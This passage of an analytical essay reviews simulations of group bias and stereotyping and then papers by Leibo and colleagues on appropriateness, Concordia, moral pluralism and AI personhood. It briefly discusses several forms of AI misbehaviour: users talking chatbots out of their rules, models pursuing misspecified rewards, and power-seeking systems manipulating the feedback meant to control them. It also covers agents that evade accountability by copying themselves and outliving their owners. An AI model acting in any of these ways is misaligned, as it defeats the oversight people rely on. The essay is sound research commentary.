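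Compared with the first experiment, the population as a whole earned only slightly less, but agents with the minority skill lost an average of 3.62 points, while those with the majority skill gained 1.36.

In the third experiment, the researchers replaced the agents a fifth at a time. The newcomers' skills were unrelated to their group label, so the difference in skill between the groups shrank with each replacement. The difference in behaviour grew anyway, because the newcomers had to sell to a decider with fixed expectations. Once all the original agents were gone, the researchers replaced the decider with an untrained network, which learned the same stereotypes from the agents' behaviour. By then the convention was keeping the population's collective rewards well below those in the second experiment.

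### People in the same game

Gelpí and colleagues also recruited 447 adults online, of whom 221 played a seller and 226 played the decider. Every seller played an agent with its group's minority skill. When the market expected the wrong resource from them, sellers became less likely to bring the one they were good at collecting, and this tendency grew as the game went on.

Participants playing the decider saw a series of coloured aliens with individual name tags and guessed what each was bringing. They relied heavily on colour, and more so in later rounds. They also came to believe that the colours reflected real differences in skill. Participants who saw the population after two rounds of replacement overestimated the share of aliens with their group's typical skill by 6.1 percentage points on average. Those who saw it after all five rounds overestimated it by 19.3 points. Only 13 per cent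 rated the aliens' world as somewhat unfair, and nobody rated it as very unfair.

The experiment tested the two halves of the loop separately. Each participant played against behaviour taken from one run of the simulation, so a person's choices could not change what the market expected or what the aliens brought. The results show that people respond to stereotyped expectations and form such expectations from stereotyped behaviour, but they don't show a group of people creating a stereotype together. The student experiment by Skrypnek and Snyder comes closer to that.

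The researchers also gave participants three questionnaires on attitudes to inequality, and had predicted that none would be related to stereotyping in the game. This held for the questionnaires on accepting hierarchy between groups and defending existing social arrangements, but not for the one on social justice. People who scored higher on that one distinguished less between majority and minority aliens, but only because they made more mistakes about the majority. They also thought the aliens' world was fairer than other participants did, so they were probably not resisting an injustice they had noticed.

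These results support the claim that people can stereotype without a motive to keep a group down. They are weaker evidence about how much such motives matter in ordinary life, because participants had no stake in whether purple aliens sold stone. Attitudes to hierarchy may matter more when the groups are real and participants belong to one of them.

### Sorrel

The Toronto laboratory's Sorrel software lets other researchers build simulations of this kind. Gelpí and colleagues wrote it in Python, partly because creating new environments in Melting Pot, the larger DeepMind collection, requires knowing a second programming language, Lua. Sorrel comes with two worlds. In Treasure Hunt, agents compete for gems. Cleanup is a version of a Melting Pot environment in which water becomes polluted unless agents clean it. A person can also play alongside the agents, and later versions optionally support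 language models.

### What the agents can show about people

The red and blue agents show that learning from reward, in surroundings that provide unequal experience, can produce in-group bias without any motive to favour one's group. The fact that people are biased is therefore not enough to infer that they have such a motive. But the result does not show that human bias arises in the same way, and it could come from learning, from such a motive, or from both. Köster and colleagues acknowledge that innate factors probably also contribute to how people behave towards groups, and that their networks are not fully realistic models of the brain.

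Reports of the 2023 talk made stronger claims. Ayad wrote that the result "possibly refutes the innateness" of explanations such as a need to belong, but showing that a motive is unnecessary for bias does not show that it is absent. Ayad also described the model as free of assumptions, and The Varsity said the bias was "derived solely from reinforcement learning". Both descriptions leave out the researchers' decision to give every agent more contact with its own colour. When the researchers changed the layout so that agents mostly met the other colour, the same learning method produced no bias.

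The agents' design also built in some assumptions. The researchers gave them a visual system suited to images, a memory and an additional training objective that rewards a network for predicting what comes next. In *Learning agents that acquire representations of social groups* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022), a commentary written with three DeepMind colleagues, two of the researchers had already called it a "common misconception" that learning-based approaches treat the mind as a blank slate. They argued that every network's design favours some solutions over others. The agents were "tabula rasa" only in the sense that they began with no social motives and no experience.

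The commentary responded to Pietraszewski's *Toward a computational theory of social groups* (2022), which proposes that the mind represents groups in conflict with a few basic building blocks. If A attacks B, a third person, C, can become involved in only four ways. A may attack C as well, B may attack C, C may join the attack on B, or C may defend B by attacking A. People work out who is on whose side from patterns like these. Leibo and colleagues replied that engineers need not build such patterns in, because a learning agent would develop them if it needed them. They presented this as a complement to the theory, not a refutation. The red and blue agents' game cannot settle whether they are right, because it contains no attacks or alliances. There seem to be no published replies to either of the 2025 studies so far.

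Bias in minimal groups is especially hard to explain by familiarity, and it is also the finding that makes innate motives look attractive. Tajfel's schoolboys favoured anonymous members of a group they had only just joined, so they had no more experience of one side than of the other. Köster and colleagues suggest that people might carry over habits from groups they already know. They may well be right, but their experiment did not test this. A test would train agents in a series of different groups, then assign them to new ones with unfamiliar colours and see whether they immediately favoured their own group.

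Gelpí and colleagues apply their stereotyping study to the finding that men and women differ more in their occupations in countries with greater gender equality, a pattern some researchers attribute to inborn interests. The simulation shows that a difference in what groups do can persist after any difference in ability has disappeared, so occupational patterns alone are poor evidence of inborn differences. It doesn't show how much of the actual gap comes from expectations, which would require data on real careers.

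## Appropriateness, norms and personhood for generative-AI agents

Between December 2024 and October 2025, Cunningham co-wrote four papers on generative AI with Joel Leibo, Alexander Vezhnevets and others. The positions in them belong to all the authors, not just Cunningham, and according to its disclaimer, the May 2025 paper does not represent the views of Google DeepMind.

Unlike the reward-trained agents, the systems in these papers start with a great deal of social knowledge. The papers discuss how such systems could behave acceptably among people who disagree about what is acceptable.

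### A theory of appropriateness

In the December 2024 paper, Leibo and colleagues compare an assistant for comedy writers with one for customer service. A mildly offensive joke may suit a comedy writer who asked for it, but not a customer with a billing problem. What is appropriate depends on what people expect from each role, even if both assistants run on the same language model.

People usually know their own role and audience, but a chatbot often has only the text of a request and cannot tell whether its user is in a library or a casino. Designers therefore make chatbots behave in ways that would be safe in the least forgiving setting. The authors think this is why chatbots so often sound like corporate helplines.

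The theory starts from conventions. Following the philosopher Ruth Millikan, the authors define a convention as a pattern of behaviour that people reproduce because of precedent. English speakers answer the phone with "hello", though another word would do as well. The authors turn this definition into a test. Take an agent that says "hello", and edit its memories so that everyone in them says "duck duck duck" instead. Write m for the original memories, m′ for the edited ones, a for the old greeting and a′ for the new one. The agent is sensitive to convention if

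p(a | m′) < p(a | m) and p(a | m′) < p(a′ | m′).

The edit makes "hello" less likely than before and less likely than the new greeting, "duck duck duck". In the full definition, the new greeting becomes more likely as the share of edited memories grows.

One person cannot change a convention, because everyone else's memories are mostly of other people's behaviour. But a convention is fragile when everyone has to play a part. In the model, the chance that a whole group performs its pattern is the product of the members' individual chances. If 100 people each do their part 99 per cent of the time, all of them do so only about 37 per cent of the time.

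In the theory, sanctions can make people do what they would rather not do, which precedent cannot. Sanctions are words or actions that express approval or disapproval, and they need not reach their target. The president will probably never hear a citizen complaining about him or her to friends, but the friends learn what their group expects of a president. When people across a large group conventionally approve or disapprove in the same way, the behaviour they encourage is a norm. Driving on the correct side of the road is both a convention and a norm. Skilful woodworking can be a norm without being a convention, since people approve of it but carpenters do it mainly to make furniture stable. Among friends and family, appropriateness depends more on shared history, such as who paid for dinner last time.

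People can state an explicit norm, such as a law or a proverb, in agreed words. They cannot do this with an implicit norm, such as how close to stand to someone in conversation, although they generally agree on what violates it. The two kinds of norm can conflict, as when the speed limit is 65 miles per hour but everyone drives at 75. A driver may then follow the law one day and the traffic the next.

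### Deciding by prediction

The authors model a person as if the brain contained a language model. An observation calls up relevant memories, which form a temporary picture of the situation. A prediction network then continues the pattern. Alice, in effect, predicts what "Alice" would do here and does it. March and Olsen's three questions, which Concordia agents answer before acting, set up this prediction. Explicit norms stay in memory, so a person has to retrieve and reason with them. Repeated experience builds implicit norms into the network, where they work automatically.

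On this account, people keep their hands out of a fire mostly because the network never predicts putting a hand in, so they don't have to weigh rewards. The authors accept that someone could restate the theory in terms of reward, but think this would be needlessly complicated because it would have to put everything a person cares about on one scale. They imagine someone who belongs both to a group that forbids alcohol and to a whisky club that favours smoky varieties. The two groups' preferences have no common unit, so the person follows one group's preferences in some settings and the other's elsewhere.

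This account fits Cunningham's earlier view that people's evaluations depend on context, but it has less support. The authors chose five features of appropriateness to explain, including its arbitrariness and how fast it can change, and then built a model that accounts for them. This is a weak test because a network that learns to predict whatever people do could fit almost any conduct. They also argue that reward-based theories have difficulty explaining customs such as amulets, which bring no material benefit. A stronger test would be for the model to correctly predict something new about human behaviour that reward-based models get wrong.

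### Concordia's actors and Game Master

Concordia implements this way of deciding in software. Its Game Master is named after the player who runs the world in tabletop role-playing games while the others each play a character. In the 2023 version, Vezhnevets and colleagues made the Game Master a special agent that tracks the state of the world, gives the other agents their observations and determines the results of their actions. If an agent tries to spend money it does not have, the Game Master can block the purchase.

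In the July 2025 redesign, Vezhnevets and colleagues build both actors and the Game Master from interchangeable components. Each entity is just a named container whose components determine what it does. One component might store memories and another make plans. When an entity has to act, its context components each contribute information, and a single acting component turns this into one action. The context components then update. Researchers can swap components individually, for example to give an actor a poorer memory and a stronger sense of social obligation, and see what changes. An entity can also represent a company or a court.

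The authors describe three uses for the library, adapted from the game designer Ron Edwards's classification of role-playing gamers. Some users want to evaluate AI systems fairly, under the same conditions. A contest at the NeurIPS conference used Concordia this way to test how well agents cope with unfamiliar social situations. Other users want drama, and might let the villain, but not the hero, know about events in the third act. Others want to simulate how real people and institutions behave. A single scenario cannot serve all three aims equally well, since a Game Master that bends the rules for a better ending spoils the simulation.

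Simulation is the hardest of these uses to justify. In 2023 Vezhnevets and colleagues said the field's highest priority should be to find out when results from such models carry over to real life. They ranked evidence of effectiveness in real life highest, followed by controlled experiments, observational data, and consistency with existing theory. A simulation that only looks realistic ranks low. It also cannot independently confirm the theory of appropriateness, because Concordia's agents already decide the way the theory describes.

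### Imitation and reinforcement learning

Leibo and colleagues' case for applying the theory to AI rests partly on how developers build AI systems. In 2024 they wrote that the most powerful systems had all learned by imitating human language, not through reinforcement learning. They thought this made much of the older writing on AI safety out of date, because it often imagined an agent pursuing a badly specified reward. A cleaning robot, for example, should throw away a stray sweet wrapper but keep a stray phone, and it is hard to write a reward that covers every such case. A language model has already learned that the phone probably belongs to someone, so its user can just tell it to behave like a human janitor. On this view, most failures are lapses of role, as when a user talks a chatbot out of its rules and it stops playing its assigned part.

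The point about common sense has held up well, but the premise about training has not. Even in 2024, developers used reinforcement learning from human feedback, which the paper lists among the ways to give a model implicit norms. OpenAI's o1, released that September, had learned to reason through large-scale reinforcement learning, and such training has since become standard for leading models. A model trained this way may understand what people mean and still learn to pursue whatever its training rewarded, so the older worry about badly specified rewards remains.

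### The case against a single morality

In the May 2025 paper, Leibo and colleagues challenge what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the assumption that rational agents with enough time and information, and without bias or coercion, would eventually agree on one ethics. They find this assumption in much writing on alignment, the effort to make AI act according to human intentions or values. Their main example is a 2004 proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. He suggested that a superintelligent AI should pursue humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had grown up closer together.

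Leibo and colleagues first argue that the axiom of convergence is optional. They suspect that AI safety can do without it, just as geometers can replace Euclid's axiom about parallel lines and still get a consistent geometry, one that suits a sphere instead of a plane.

They then give reasons to doubt the axiom. Deep disagreements do not seem to go away with more education, information or time to think. People also disagree about what makes an argument good, such as an experiment, a sacred text or the word of an elder, so further debate may not settle anything. It is also hard to reduce morality to a common core, because breaking a purely local rule can feel just as wrong as breaking one that other cultures share, and people cannot easily tell the two apart.

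The next premise is that societies hold together despite such disagreement. Courts, legislatures and habits of compromise allow people with incompatible values to live together, and those who lose a dispute often accept the result because they accept the procedure. The authors borrow the philosopher Richard Rorty's comparison of moral progress to sewing a large patchwork quilt. They conclude that designers should worry less about finding the right values for AI and more about managing disagreement over how it behaves.

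The argument is weakest where it moves from real people to ideal reasoners. No society has had unlimited time and perfect information, so persistent disagreement among real people is little evidence of what they would conclude with both. Yudkowsky's definition also covers only the wishes on which people's extrapolated views converge, so it does not require them to agree about everything. The practical argument is stronger because it holds even if there is one correct morality. Nobody can currently prove to everyone else what that morality is, and an AI that imposed it would meet resistance.

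From this argument the authors draw four design principles:

- Contextual grounding means giving a system more of the information that people use to judge a situation, such as the users' region and social roles. Much of this is private, so the authors want strong privacy protection alongside it.
- Community customization lets groups shape the norms of the systems they use. Automated filters often rate drag queens' posts as toxic, for example, because they miss the playful use of insults.
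- Continual adaptation means that a system keeps learning from approval and disapproval after its release.
- Polycentric governance, an idea from the political economist Elinor Ostrom, divides authority among users, developers, platforms and regulators.

In practice, one company could supply a base model with fundamental safeguards, and other developers could adapt it. A comedy assistant for a religiously conservative country would then differ from one for a liberal country. Researchers in pluralistic alignment also take moral diversity seriously, but they mostly try to make one system represent many views, while Leibo and colleagues want many systems. Someone who believes in an objective morality could still accept all four principles.

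### Unjust norms and powerful systems

Leibo and colleagues conceded in 2024 that community customization is risky when a community has bad norms. Many societies once treated slavery as appropriate, and present-day norms of helpfulness still leave women with more than their share of unrewarding work. They also considered an extremist network that instructs its chatbot to deny the Holocaust. They would make the base model's provider responsible for fundamental safety, ethical and legal safeguards, but admit that no single rule determines when the provider should block a community's changes. In 2025 they added that rejecting universal values does not prevent societies from condemning war crimes or defending the procedures that protect pluralism.

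This reply moves the dispute to the base model. Whoever writes its safeguards must decide, for everyone, which norms no community may override, which is close to the decision the authors hoped to avoid. Unhappy users could move to another community, but the authors acknowledge that this may be too hard if their friends stay behind. A chatbot that keeps learning from its community could also pick up an unfair convention, as the replacement market decider did in the stereotyping simulation by Gelpí and colleagues.

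Another objection is that managing disagreement seems a poor defence against an AI system that seeks power. Leibo and colleagues reply that people and organisations seek power too, and that the danger comes when any of them gains enough to overwhelm the rest. They would rather strengthen institutions that can check power-seeking than rely solely on removing the motive from each system, which may be impossible. To guard against a system manipulating the feedback meant to control it, they propose designing decentralised feedback that grows stronger under attack.

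They do not explain how to build such feedback, which is the central problem. Courts and regulators can restrain people and companies partly because no person or company is vastly more capable than everyone else. These institutions might fail the first time anyone needed them to restrain an AI system that was. Better institutions would still help with weaker systems, but they would not remove the need to get a powerful system's own aims right.

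### Personhood as a bundle

Some AI agents may have no owner to sanction when they cause harm. In October 2025 Leibo and colleagues imagined an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it then harms someone, the victim has nobody to sue. Maritime law solved a similar problem by letting people sue a ship, which does not require believing that the ship is conscious. The owner may be abroad or hidden behind shell companies, but a court can seize the ship and, if the owner does not come forward to settle the claim, sell it to pay the victim.

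The authors regard personhood in general as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society confers, and argue that societies can separate the items in the bundle. Ostrom and Edella Schlager had described property in the same way. For example, someone may have the right to use land but not to sell it. The ship's personhood consists mostly of responsibilities. In 2017 New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person, with the emphasis on what people owe the river, which local Māori regard as an ancestor.

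An AI could have a different combination of rights and duties. In one example, a "Chartered Autonomous Entity" could own property, make contracts and exist indefinitely. In return, it would have to keep to its mandate, be transparent, avoid systemic harm and maintain itself. A temporary version would not have the right to exist indefinitely and would have to delete itself under specified conditions. Neither would need the right to vote.

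A court would also need to find the same agent again. An agent could escape punishment by copying itself and obtaining new credentials, whereas people cannot easily change their bodies or relationships. The authors therefore discuss compulsory registration, either with money at stake or with other parties agreeing to supervise the agent. They also borrow from Roman law, in which a slave owner could give a slave a separate fund for business and was liable only up to the fund's value. An AI agent could likewise be required to hold capital or insurance against the damage it might cause.

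The comparison with ships is incomplete because seizing a ship puts pressure on an owner who wants it back, and an ownerless AI has nobody to pressure in this way. A court could still compensate victims from the agent's funds or shut the agent down, but it could deter the agent only if the agent acts to avoid losses. Leibo and colleagues cite an argument by Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein that property rights would give AI systems something to lose. A practical kind of rationality is therefore relevant after all, at least for agents that a society wants to deter.

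Many philosophers go further and base personhood on rationality, the capacity to understand duties and act on reasons. Leibo and colleagues agree that this works well in medicine, where doctors need a competent patient's consent. But New Zealand made a river a person, even though a river cannot consent to a dam. A defender of the rationality view could answer that the river is a person only in law, and that moral personhood is a separate matter. Leibo and colleagues do not divide the two so sharply. In their theory, the community confers both statuses, legal personhood through explicit norms and moral personhood through implicit ones.

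Consciousness poses a more serious challenge. If a being can suffer, it seems wrong to hurt it whether or not any community recognises it as a person. The authors grant that asking "does it suffer?" has served animal welfare well, but argue that this question leaves out other reasons for protection. A family that has spent decades talking to an AI trained on a late grandmother's diaries and messages might fight its deletion even if they were sure it felt nothing. The authors make a similar point about responsibilities. Whether an AI would be a good executor of a will depends on its competence and its faithfulness to the dead person's values, which a test for consciousness would not measure.

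These cases show that some rights and duties do not depend on consciousness, but consciousness may still matter to welfare. The family's attachment is a reason to protect that AI, but it would do nothing for one that suffered and had nobody to speak for it. The authors also adopt the principle that "any theory that declares most people to be irrational or immoral is untenable". Taken literally, this would have counted against abolitionists wherever most people accepted slavery. The authors deny that they are relativists, and say that people can criticise one set of norms from the standpoint of another and point to the harm a practice does. But someone still has to decide whose harm counts, and many people use consciousness to decide that. The pragmatic account is therefore more convincing about who should pay for damage than about who deserves protection.
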